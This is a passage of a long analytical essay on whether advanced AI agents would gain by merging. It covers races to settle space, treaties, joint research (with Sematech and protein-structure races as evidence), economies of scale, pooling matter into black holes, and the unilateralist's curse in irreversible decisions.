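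Secrecy makes the race worthwhile again, because the poorer group can aim a few very fast probes at the best targets and the richer group has to guess which ones. Once both groups have reached the highest speed a probe can survive, neither has an advantage, and the outcome depends on whose probe happens to get through. Sandberg compares extra probes to lottery tickets. A group that keeps launching them can use up any amount of resources.

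A group can also use the resources it gains early to launch faster ships later. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its much poorer rival would take 361 years if it went straight there. If the rival first spends between 7 and 40 years settling nearby stars and uses their resources for the launch, it can get there first, in as little as 214 years. The richer group could prevent this by taking the nearby stars itself.

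Dai raised the same possibilities in a forum thread, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. He cited Hanson's paper as a reason to see space settlement as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this possible but pretty unlikely. He said he had not looked into it seriously, but his understanding was that a very small fraction of resources could launch a huge number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so burning more resources would not win more space.

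Dai first answered with an argument written by a language model that racers would have to convert almost all nearby matter into propulsion. Another participant objected that it contained no numbers, and Dai agreed that it was not conclusive. His own replies are better. A racer that cannot gain by going faster can send more ships. There may also be a distance beyond which direct flights aren't worthwhile, perhaps ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies. If so, settlers advance in hops, and colonies in the middle always have tempting targets ahead of them. If they can also convert a star's mass to energy quickly, for example with small black holes, they can burn each galaxy as fuel to reach the next one first.

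By a rough calculation, rivals racing to settle space burn a larger share of their winnings if they expand in many small hops than in a few large ones. Suppose two equal rivals settle space in rounds, can spend in each round everything they won in the last, and divide each prize in proportion to effort. As with the two galaxies earlier, they burn everything they hold whenever the prize is worth at least twice as much. If every prize is that large, only the winnings of the final round survive. If each round offers ten times as much as the one before, the rivals burn a tenth of everything they ever win. If each round offers twice as much, they burn half. If they can fly from one solar system straight to all ten billion stars of a galaxy, they burn at most a ten-billionth of it, because they have only one solar system's resources to spend.

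A race to settle space wastes a lot only if hops are short, stars can be harvested quickly and rivals are still evenly matched at each new frontier. Extra ships must also keep improving a racer's chances. One ship is enough to claim an empty star that nobody else has reached, so sending more there adds nothing. Extra ships do help if several fleets arrive together and fight over the star. This can happen even if settled stars are secure, since none of the fleets holds the new star yet.

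Another participant in the discussion at first thought Hanson was probably right. After spending some time on the question, he put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy at about 30%, partly because settlers can probably reach all its stars in one or two hops. He was more worried about the spaces between galaxies. He thought nobody yet has a strong argument either way, which seems fair.

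The forum essay *Relativistic Colonization* describes the gloomiest scenario. Its probes collect matter and copy themselves in flight, so a swarm can settle a whole galaxy as it passes through. An ordinary probe that lands 20,000 years before the swarm arrives can settle at most the stars within 20,000 light years, and the swarm gets most of the rest. To use the matter it collects, the swarm must accelerate that matter to its own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The faster the swarm goes, the more it throws away, and the harder the remainder is for anyone else to use. The essay concludes that a large part of all resources, perhaps most, would end up as rocket fuel.

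A commenter replied that accelerating the collected matter would take a huge amount of energy, and that a probe would do better to fly straight at 99% of light speed than to zigzag between stars at 99.9%. The essay's defence was that the swarm could stop rarely enough to keep its average speed above 90% of light speed. The swarm would get little fuel from interstellar gas, because at the density Sandberg uses, a square metre of collector would sweep up about one kilogram while crossing the Milky Way. Most of the fuel would have to come from stars, and it's hard to see how probes could consume those without stopping for a long time.

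### Policing the stars

Two agents that wanted to avoid even a small chance of a ruinous race could divide space by treaty. Greenblatt expected such negotiations to be easy because he thought few agents would value expansion for its own sake. An agent that did would have no reason to save resources and might refuse any deal.

Enforcing the treaty is harder. Sandberg warns that coordination can't be enforced over large distances, so settlers who leave without good rules could later cause major waste. A colony a thousand light years away could launch an illegal probe, and nobody at home would know for a thousand years.

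This matters less if settlement takes one hop, because the agents then have to watch only the launch sites in their home systems until probes are on their way to all the stars worth having. With many hops, every settled star becomes a new launch site, and no inspector can stay close to all of them. The race also burns the most resources in this case.

A treaty could still work if the agents put its rules into the probes before launch and inspected each other's probes, much as Forethought's two countries would inspect each other's AIs. The colonies would have to inherit the rules. Alternatively, the agents could jointly build a limited agent whose only task is to enforce the division, and send copies of it with the probes.

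Dai's method of merging depends on the same kind of inspection. A merger would remove the rival, but the merged agent would still have to trust billions of distant colonies to keep its goals. If the goals drifted, the colonies could start racing each other much as Hanson described. A merger may therefore not end the race for good unless agents can make goals that last, and agents that can do that can probably also make a treaty that lasts.

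### Waiting for a colder universe

Racing tempts agents to use resources early, and Sandberg thinks that most of their value lies in using them in the far future. He writes that using them too early can lose a factor of 10³⁰. The figure comes from the aestivation hypothesis, which he published with Armstrong and Milan Ćirković. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.)

The hypothesis rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that a computer releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of information it erases, where k is a constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. The background radiation in space is at about 2.7 kelvin today. As the universe expands, the temperature should fall to something like 10⁻³⁰ kelvin after a trillion years or more. The same amount of energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. An agent that wanted to run as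 many happy minds as possible should therefore claim its stars, stop them from burning if it can, and do almost nothing until then. Dai's paperclip AI would gain nothing by waiting, because making paperclips doesn't take less energy in the cold.

In 2019 the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, together with Hanson, replied that the hypothesis tacitly assumes a computer can get rid of its heat only by sending it into the background radiation. The universe today also contains vast amounts of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and this matter can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit the computer erases. Its capacity does not grow if the agent waits. If Bennett, Riedel and Hanson are right, the factor of 10³⁰ disappears, and the agent might as well compute now.

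Even if they are wrong, an owner who is safe from attack can wait without merging. Its neighbours' use of their own stars doesn't reduce its holdings, barring disasters that can spread across a galaxy. It has to hurry only to claim stars that nobody owns yet, and it can leave those unused once it has claimed them.

An owner that waits must keep its stars safe for an extremely long time. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them each year, it would almost certainly lose them within a trillion years. At one in 100 billion per year, its chance of still holding them would be about 0.005%, and a 10³⁰-fold gain would still make waiting a good bet for an agent that simply wants as much computation as possible. So a small risk of theft would not always force such an owner to use its stars early, but it easily could if the gain from waiting were small.

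A patient owner might do better still by lending energy to an impatient one in return for a larger amount later. But the debt would fall due after a trillion years, when the borrower may have nothing left to repay it with. A merged agent would have no debt to collect, since it could spend some of the stars early on the impatient party's goals and save the rest for the patient party's. The size of this gain depends on how the dispute over aestivation is resolved and on finding two agents that differ so much in patience.

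## Pooling research and production

Agents that have divided every unowned star between them can waste a lot by doing the same work twice. If two agents both want a better engine, each may spend a century inventing it and will then design and build its own factories to make it.

Joint research would help the agents in three ways. They would do the work for each discovery only once. They could try more approaches, because their two teams would no longer both pick the most promising one. And both would have the results immediately, whereas separately, one might have to buy, steal or rediscover what the other knows. Using knowledge doesn't use it up, so an agent that shares a discovery loses only the advantage of being alone in knowing it.

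### Two teams and two lines of research

Suppose two rivals want the same discovery, which is worth 1 unit, and each can try one of two lines of research. One line has a 50% chance of working and the other has a 20% chance. If both rivals succeed, they split the 1 unit. If they choose the same line, they both succeed or both fail.

If both take the better line, each expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rival that switches to the other line succeeds 20% of the time and has to share the prize in half of those cases, so it expects 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15. Neither switches, and the chance of a discovery is 50%. A joint plan would put one team on each line. That plan fails only if both lines fail (0.5 × 0.8 = 40%), so the chance of a discovery rises to 60%.

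Rivals will spread across different lines of research without coordinating if the second line is good enough. In this example, a rival does better by switching to the second line when its chance of success is above a third. Joint planning therefore helps only when that chance is lower, and it can raise the overall chance of success to 67% at most.

The rivals could get the same 60% chance of success without merging, by agreeing to share the prize equally whoever wins it. Each would then expect 0.3 if the teams worked on different lines and 0.25 if they worked on the same one, so neither would have to check which line the other had chosen. They would still have to check that both were doing research. The team on the weaker line adds 10 percentage points to the joint chance of success but receives only half the benefit, 0.05. If its research costs 0.07, it would rather stay idle and share the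 other's winnings, even though the research is worth its cost to the two together.

### How much duplication wastes

Economists who study growth often assume that research produces new knowledge in proportion to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ usually lies between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the new knowledge.

Take λ = 0.75 and two equal laboratories. If they make exactly the same discoveries, they know no more between them than one of them would alone. A single laboratory of twice the size would produce 2^0.75 = 1.68 times as much, or 68% more. The gain grows with the number of laboratories and shrinks as λ falls:

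| Laboratories that fully duplicate each other | Output if pooled, λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.34 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.62 | 3.16 |

Pooling less than doubles output because of crowding within the larger team. Its members have the same ideas at the same time, wait for the same equipment, and move on to less promising problems as they use up the best ones. This happens inside any team, so a merger would not remove it. With λ = 0.75, crowding reduces the merged laboratory's output from 2 units to 1.68.

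Full duplication is also an extreme assumption. If each laboratory duplicates half of the other's discoveries, together they make 1.5 units of distinct discoveries, and pooling adds only 12%. If the overlap is less than about a third, a pooled team that follows the formula does no better than the separate ones, and a merged agent would do best to keep the laboratories separate.

Estimates of λ aren't enough to determine how much a merger would gain. Economists usually have to estimate λ from whole industries or countries, where many rival teams work, so the estimates reflect both overlap between rivals and crowding inside each team. Two industries could have the same λ and gain very different amounts from a merger.

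Faster research is also worth less to agents that can wait. If pooling cuts a research programme from 100 years to 60, the agents can use its results 40 years earlier. In that time, a star like the Sun gives off less than a hundred-millionth of its remaining light. Once the agents know everything useful, they have no more research to pool. The gain could still be large if the agents want things soon, or if research uses a large share of their resources.

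### Fourteen chipmakers

In 1987, fourteen American semiconductor firms set up a joint research organisation, Sematech, after losing a large part of the world market to Japanese firms. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales each year, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million, and the US government supplied nearly half of the budget of roughly $200 million. More than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from the members.

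Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether members spent more or less on research as a result of joining. They considered two reasons firms might join. Firms might be committing each other to research that no firm would pay for alone because its benefits leak to competitors. In that case members' total spending should rise, though by no more than the 1% of sales they paid in. Or firms might be sharing the cost of work that each would otherwise do separately, in which case total spending should fall.

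Members of Sematech, the US semiconductor research consortium, spent between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points less of their sales on research than they would otherwise have done, even counting their payments to the consortium. Irwin and Klenow estimated this by comparing 71 firms, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993, and adjusting for each firm's usual spending, its age and conditions in each year. The cut came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Taxpayers were contributing up to $100 million a year, which replaced some of the private money, so the total saving on research was probably nearer $200 million.

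The estimate measures members only against outsiders. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% after, while outsiders' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. Firms also chose whether to join, and those that expected to need less research of their own may have been keener to do so. More importantly, nobody knows whether members got the same knowledge for less money. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on productivity, but the figures for individual firms varied too much to show one. Intel's estimate that it was saving $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year, is encouraging, but it is the company's own.

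In Japan, government-sponsored consortia seem to have increased research spending rather than reduced it. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that firms that often took part spent more on research and got more out of it. A firm whose research becomes more productive might sensibly do more of it, so this doesn't contradict the American result, but it does make a fall in spending a poor test of whether pooling works.

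In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara counted firms' patents before, during and after they took part in consortia. Consortia did better when members had more knowledge that could spread between them, and best when they worked on basic research. They did slightly worse when members sold competing products, presumably because firms are reluctant to teach competitors things that will help them take their customers. Agents whose holdings are perfectly safe have less to fear, because a neighbour that learns their secrets still cannot take what they own. But they would still have reason to keep quiet about discoveries that help in a race for unowned resources, and about anything that might make attack easier.

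### What rivalry adds

A merger removes competition, and competition can make researchers work faster. The best measurements of this come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Each structure comes with objective measures of how well the model fits the experimental data, so other researchers can judge how carefully the team worked.

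*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used what scientists knew beforehand to predict how much attention each protein structure would get. The most promising structures were 60% more likely than the least promising to attract competing teams. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, but the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

To check whether work on promising proteins was worse simply because those proteins are harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was much weaker for those groups, which suggests that the race to publish lowered quality.

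Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to start the experiment again. In Hill and Stein's illustration, a careful team needs a year. If a hasty team spends six months first, another team still has to spend a year doing the work properly, so the same result takes 18 months of work. They estimate that redoing rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

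Losing a race doesn't stop the duplicate work either. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. That is good for the scientists who lose, but it gives them little reason to avoid a project that somebody else has probably started.

Rivalry did speed up research. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine that they had promising early results. Those told that another team was almost certainly doing the same work expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that they probably had no competitors expected to take 17. The hurried group planned to skip a few checks, but its overall level of care was only 3.4% lower. Scientists in other fields gave similar answers. Only a tenth of the researchers contacted replied, and they were describing imaginary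 projects. The real structures show a much larger loss of quality, so the survey probably understates the harm.

Merged agents would not necessarily be worse off without the extra speed that competition brings. People hurry because they want the credit, and they might work more slowly without a competitor. An agent that wants the discovery itself already has a reason to work, and it can decide how much delay an extra check is worth. Rivals work faster than that because each also wants to avoid coming second, even though the two together lose nothing when one beats the other.

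### One firm for everything

Agents could also gain by pooling production. Many industries have economies of scale, meaning that each unit takes fewer resources to produce as output grows. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that companies still stop growing because coordination costs, including the agency costs in his 2008 message, rise faster than the number of people involved. A company staffed by copies of one AI that all want the same thing would avoid nearly all of these costs and could grow much bigger. Considering output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy.

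One of his examples is a merger of two monopolies in different industries. Suppose one agent is the only maker of engines, which cost 2 each to build, and another is the only maker of ships, which each need one engine and nothing else. Other agents would take 10 ships if they were free, and one fewer for each unit added to the price.

If the engine maker and the shipbuilder are separate, the engine maker does best by charging 6 for an engine. The shipbuilder adds its own margin and charges 8 for a ship, so it sells only two. The engine maker earns 8 and the shipbuilder 4. A merged maker would charge 6 for a ship, sell four, and earn 16, and the buyers would be better off too.

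The two makers could also get the 16 under a contract in which the shipbuilder pays a fixed fee and then buys engines at cost. That works if both know what ships will sell for. But Dai points out that agents with different goals can't simply ask each other for such information. A buyer who values an engine at 10 will claim to value it at 3 if the price depends on the answer.

Suppose the engine costs 2 to build and a buyer is equally likely to value it at 3 or at 10, but the seller can't tell which. If the seller charges 3, it always sells and earns 1. If it charges 10, it sells half the time and earns 4 on average, so it charges 10. A buyer who values the engine at 3 then doesn't get one, which on average wastes 0.5 of the 4.5 units that the pair could have gained. A merged agent would build the engine in either case.

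Advanced agents may have a way around this that companies lack. If buyers can let the seller inspect their goals, the buyer with the low valuation will do so to get the lower price. The other buyer will refuse, and the seller can infer from the refusal that its valuation is high. An agent that can inspect another well enough to merge with it can probably also inspect it well enough to trade with it.

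Contracts work less well for investments that nobody can describe in advance. Suppose A can spend 3 units adapting a factory to B's needs, which will create 5 units of value if B then cooperates. Once A has spent the money, the two bargain over the 5 and split it evenly, so A gets only 2.5. Because A expects to lose money this way, it never adapts the factory. A merged agent would adapt it and make a net gain of 2.

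Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a model of this kind to ask when a head office should own everything. Two local managers and the head office each make an effort that no contract can specify, then bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns the shop can fall back on it if the talks fail, and so tries harder. Ownership by the head office is certain to be better if running the shops together multiplies the value of a manager's effort by more than 1 + 3a, where a is the share of that value that the manager could get alone. If a manager could get half of it alone, the threshold is 2.5.

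Parts of a merged agent do not bargain with each other, so they don't need anything to fall back on, and any advantage of joint control would be enough to justify merging. The other classic argument for separate owners is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 claim that central planners can never gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument as well, because it can turn more of that knowledge into data that a head office can copy and process.

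Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that some difficulties in coordinating don't come from conflicting goals. He wrote that when he worked in large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand. Explaining a whole plan to everyone in an organisation takes effort even if everyone wants it to succeed.

Dai answered that a single owner can avoid those costs by running each division as if it were an independent company and stepping in only where coordination clearly helps. The result should be no worse than separate companies. This usually fails with people, partly because managers behave differently when they know the owner may step in, but that problem also comes from conflicting goals.

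Shah pointed out that divisions without outside competitors still lose a source of information about who does the job well. Dai thought separate accounts for each division would supply much of that information. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting goals are the larger problem, but Dai remained somewhat unsure because Hanson had said that coordination can be poor even when values match perfectly.

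Dai's argument shows that one agent could run a very large economy. But each of two advanced agents could get most of the economies of scale without merging, by filling its own territory with copies of itself. A merger adds only the economies of scale that remain at that size. If designing a factory takes as much work as building 100 of them, and each agent builds a million, sharing the design saves them one part in 20,000 of their total work. Distance reduces the gain further, since factories in different galaxies cannot share much apart from designs.

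### Copies that learn together

Firms also get better at making things by making them. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, report that the cost of producing semiconductors falls steeply with experience, and that firms keep most of what they learn to themselves, although a significant part reaches other firms. Two firms with equal experience would each have twice as much if they shared everything. If each doubling of experience cut costs by 20%, and neither firm had learned from the other before, merging would immediately cut both firms' costs by 20%.

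AI systems may be able to share experience far more completely than people can. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself to write code or deal with customers, and then absorbs what each has learned. He expects such firms to be much larger than today's, but gives his sketch only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also doubts that a single firm would inevitably take over the economy. He thinks internal plans drift from reality unless something outside the firm, such as profit and loss, keeps testing them.

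This objection may apply less to a merged agent with a definite goal. A firm needs a market to learn what customers want, but an agent that wants paperclips can measure its success by counting them. It would still need to find out which methods work best, which it could do by having two divisions try different ones.

The forum essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that people need prices and contracts because they cannot share what is in their heads. An AI that masters a new skill, by contrast, can copy the relevant weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned, to another AI. The essay questions why such AIs would stay separate enough to trade at all.

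Commenters objected that if AIs keep learning by changing their weights, two copies with different experiences may become incompatible, so one could replace the other but the two could not easily combine what they know. Copies could exchange written notes instead, but each can process only a limited amount of text at once. The essay's writer replied that a summary would usually be enough, because people become competent in most jobs within three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general skill that an AI would already have.

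All of this concerns copies of one AI. Two agents considering a merger probably have different designs, and it may be impossible to combine their weights. In Dai's version of a merger, they hand their information to a newly built third AI, which would have to learn from both sets of records. It would have to do this only once and could then copy itself as often as it liked.

Two separate agents could also exchange weights and designs. But as another commenter pointed out, the receiver has to make sure that the code serves its own interests and not the sender's. Some knowledge, such as a mathematical proof or the melting point of an alloy, is easy to check, but a trained network is much harder. A hidden flaw in the network could do great damage even to an agent that no outside force can attack.

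### All the matter in one black hole

Agents might gain far more from pooling matter than from pooling factories. A computer gives off heat when it erases bits, and that heat carries entropy, a measure of disorder. Over a long enough time, agents that mainly want to compute may run short of places to put this entropy. Dai has pointed out that a black hole is an unusually good place for it because the amount it can hold grows with the square of its mass, so one black hole made from the agents' combined matter could hold more than several separate ones.

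*Does Heavy Baloney Violate the Second Law?* (University of Illinois, 2011) explains that a black hole's entropy depends on its surface area, which grows as the square of its mass. When two black holes merge, they lose some mass as gravitational waves, but the entropy still rises. *Cosmological Budget of Entropy from Merging Black Holes* (Chen, Jani and Kephart, 2026) notes that black holes already contain more entropy than anything else in the observable universe.

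If n agents each build a black hole of mass m, the holes can together hold nm² units of entropy. If the agents put all their matter into one hole, it can hold (nm)² = n²m², which is n times as much. A black hole with the mass of the Sun can hold about 10⁷⁷ bits. A hundred billion of them, roughly a galaxy's worth, can hold 10⁸⁸ bits, and a single hole with the same total mass can hold 10⁹⁹.

Dai also suggested how the agents might share the capacity. Suppose Alice has 3 units of mass and Bob has 2. Alone they would get 9 and 4, and together they get 25. Alice's contribution is 9 if she joins first and 25 − 4 = 21 if she joins last, which averages 15. Bob's is 4 or 16, which averages 10. Giving each agent their average contribution leaves both 6 better off than alone. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value, and here it matches division in proportion to mass.

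Several physical limits stand in the way:

- The agents have to bring the matter together, which takes energy and time, and they can never gather more than the matter within reach.
- A black hole's entropy grows whatever falls in, so a rock thrown into it uses up capacity that waste heat could have used. To use all of the capacity, agents would have to send in heat at about the hole's own temperature, which for the mass of the Sun is 60 billionths of a kelvin. By a rough calculation this would take as long as the hole needs to evaporate.
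- Evaporation takes about 10⁶⁷ years for the mass of the Sun, and the time grows with the cube of the mass. A galaxy-sized hole would therefore need around 10¹⁰⁰ years to fill, and per year it would accept less heat at full efficiency than a small one.
- The hole eventually gives the heat back as radiation, although a larger hole keeps it much longer.

Cold, empty space may also be a better place than a black hole to dump waste heat. A black hole would have to weigh as much as 6 × 10²² Suns to be colder than the 10⁻³⁰ kelvin that space should eventually reach, and Sandberg counts only 10²² stars within reach. At that temperature, the mass-energy of one Sun could provide enough energy to erase about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, ten times what a black hole made from the whole galaxy could store. If Sandberg and his co-authors are right that agents should wait for the cold, pooling matter gains them nothing.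 If the argument is wrong, the black hole remains attractive, but only to agents that care about computation, unlike the paperclip AI, and are patient enough to fill it.

### Licences and joint ventures

Separate agents could get much of the gain from joint research by licensing their results to each other. If one develops engines and the other develops habitats, both can use every discovery without duplicating the research. They would have to agree on the division of work beforehand, since a licence sold after a discovery comes too late to prevent duplication.

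The price of an idea is hard to settle, because a buyer cannot judge what the idea is worth before seeing it and no longer needs to pay afterward. Patents solve this for companies by letting a buyer read the idea but not use it without permission. Advanced agents might instead build a small joint AI that examines the idea, reports only what it is worth, and then deletes itself.

In a joint venture, the partners also have to agree on what to study. Sematech at first spent most of its money on its own research into making chips. Between 1989 and 1991, its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million. Three of its fourteen members left in 1992 and 1993, all complaining about the change of direction. Merged agents would choose priorities by maximising their combined goal, so disagreements like this could not break up the programme. However, they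 would have to fix permanently how much weight each agent's original goal gets, probably before they knew which discoveries were possible.

Sematech originally gave its members exclusive licenses to its results for two years, which gave firms a reason to join, but it later dropped the rule. An agent that joins a research venture can usually leave with what it has learned, though it may lose access to later results.

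A shared black hole is harder to leave. The partners could run it as a joint venture, with shares in proportion to the mass each put in, and weigh it from time to time to check whether anyone had used more than its share. But nobody can take matter back out, except as the faint radiation the hole gives off, and whoever controls the space around it decides who may use it. An agent's own stars are safe, but once it has put its matter into a common hole, it depends on its partners to let it use the hole. If it doubts that any treaty will hold for 10⁶⁷ years, it has a reason to insist on a merger before it gives up its matter.

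## Decisions that cannot be undone

Matter that goes into a shared black hole can't come out, so the partners need to be right before they start. Most decisions are easier to correct, since an agent that builds a bad factory can scrap it. Separate agents tend to take irreversible actions too often and too early. This can happen even if they all want the same thing and none of them can take anything from the others.

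### The most optimistic agent decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich landowner in Australia, had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England so he could hunt them. He expected them to do little harm, but they became the country's most hated pest and ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits before him, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for all of them.

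In the model, N unselfish agents each want to take the step only if its true value to the group, V, is positive. They don't know V, so each goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. The estimate is V plus a random error that is independent of the other agents' errors. If V is negative, each agent goes ahead by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that its error is no larger than x. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

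Suppose the step is worth −1, any one of five agents can take it, and their estimates of its value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each agent then has a 31% chance of wrongly deciding to take the step. All five hold back only 0.69⁵ = 16% of the time, so the step happens 84% of the time. If they averaged their estimates and acted on the result, many of the errors would cancel, and they would take the step only 13% of the time.

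Averaging also makes the agents miss good steps more often. If a step is worth +1, at least one of five separate agents takes it 99.7% of the time, while a group that acts on its average estimate takes it 87% of the time.

Bostrom and his co-authors discuss several other rules, which the table applies to this example. The last column assumes that good and bad steps are equally common, so a group that always knew the truth would average 0.5.

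| Rule | Bad step happens | Good step happens | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 84% | 99.7% | 0.08 |
| One agent decides for all | 31% | 69% | 0.19 |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 2.2 | 25% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | 17% | 83% | 0.33 |
| They act on the average estimate | 13% | 87% | 0.37 |
| All must agree | 0.3% | 16% | 0.08 |

Five agents who act separately do worse than if one of them, chosen arbitrarily, decided for everyone. They can do much better without communicating if each sets a higher bar for acting, and in this example the best bar is about 2.2. Similarly, the winner of an auction is probably the bidder who overestimated the prize most, so a careful bidder offers less than its own estimate. An agent about to take an irreversible step should likewise ask what the step is worth given that nobody else has thought it worth taking.

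A majority vote gets the five agents almost nine tenths of what they would get by averaging their estimates. They could agree to vote without merging, so only the increase from 0.33 to 0.37 in the table might need a merger. They could also agree by contract to average their estimates, but if their goals differ, an agent that wants the irreversible step for its own reasons will report a huge estimate, which wouldn't help it in a yes-or-no vote. Merging would remove the reason to exaggerate because the agents would then share the same goals.

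Averaging looks less attractive to agents that start from different beliefs. In Dai's example of the alien safe, each of the two AIs expected the other's opinion to make its own good guess worse. Such an agent would still gain something from a joint decision, because the others could no longer act on what it considers their mistakes.

Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite problem, because one party can block a good step. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and his co-authors retell, the dead god Baldr may return if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. With five agents who can each veto, a step worth +1 happens only 16% of the time. A treaty among advanced agents might well have this problem if each party insists on a veto. The parties may still prefer a veto for acts that could destroy everything.

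Some people doubt that the curse does much harm in practice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not be better off if people had always followed their advice, since mavericks opposed by most of their contemporaries started much of what we now call progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog essay, argues from that concession. In the example above, the critics would be right if more than about 85% of the steps that agents consider are good, because five agents who each act on their own estimates then do better than five who act on the average. But a group that knew this could lower its threshold for acting.

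Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have offset too much deference to authority in the past. History is also a poor guide to the worst irreversible acts, because it contains only mistakes that people survived.

### Rushing to be first

Separate agents may also act before they know enough. Suppose a project costs 100, can't be undone, and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. An agent that starts now expects to gain 110 − 100 = 10. If it waits one period, it learns the project's value and starts only if that value is 180. It then gains 80 half the time, or 40 on average. Taking off a tenth for the delay leaves 36.

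Economists call the extra 26 "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as developing a wild area. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account for business investments.

If nobody owns the project and a rival would take it first, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent starts at once and settles for 10. Economists call this preemption. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analyzed it in 1985 for two firms that can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. Each firm tries to adopt before the other, which pushes adoption earlier than either would like, to the point where being first is no better than being second.

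Two rivals might still wait. If both wait and then toss a coin for the project, each expects 18, which is better than 10. With four rivals, each expects only 9 from waiting, so somebody will move first. The same happens with two rivals if, like the players in Dai's model of the two galaxies, they race for the project once it has proved valuable. Each would then use up 20 to win an average of 40, so each would expect only 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 from waiting.

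Secure ownership solves this problem. If the rivals agree that A owns the project and B receives half of any profit, A can wait as long as it likes, because B can't take the project. In the same way, the owner of a claimed star can leave it unused.

Agents may even wait too long when they already own all the projects. Suppose A and B each own a project that cannot be undone, both projects will turn out to have the same value, and the only way to learn that value is to try one. Going first is worth 10, and going second, after seeing the other's result, is worth 36. Each would rather go second, so both may wait indefinitely. A merged agent would start one project now and the other only if the first succeeds, for a total of 46. A contract in which B pays A 13 to go first achieves the same total and leaves each with 23.

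Ownership doesn't help when any agent can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose several agents detect an alien civilisation and each wants to decide what the first message says. They would all do better to study the aliens for a thousand years before sending one, but any of them may prefer to send a hasty message rather than let a rival's arrive first.

Haste also makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because early estimates are less accurate. Suppose that waiting would halve the standard deviation of the errors in the first example, from 2 to 1. Five agents acting separately would then take the harmful step 58% of the time instead of 84%. If they acted on their average estimate, waiting would cut the chance of the mistake from 13% to about 1%, a much larger proportional reduction.

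### Disasters that spread

The worst irreversible act would be one that destroys everyone's territory, and the clearest candidate is triggering vacuum decay. Physicists use "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Ours may be the lowest only among nearby states, like a hollow partway down a hillside. If so, a strong enough disturbance could push a small region into a lower state. A region below a critical size would shrink away, but a larger one would grow at nearly the speed of light. The laws of physics inside it would be so different that chemistry as we know it would be impossible.

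Experts disagree about whether vacuum decay could happen and whether anyone could cause it. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 105 physicists, of whom 20 answered. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is unstable. Seven said between 70% and 95%, seven said 10% or less, and six said 50%, often to mean that nobody can know. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts that the vacuum is unstable, but this prediction assumes the theory holds at energies far higher than any experiment has reached.

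The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if the vacuum is unstable. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, and five said 90% or more. The reported average of 18.8% is hard to reconcile with those counts, since five answers of 90% would already bring it to 22.5%. Almost nobody's answer was close to the average anyway. Some of the physicists who said zero argued that the early universe was so hot, and so many natural experiments have happened since, that any possible trigger would already have caused decay. Those near 100% argued that an advanced enough civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow.

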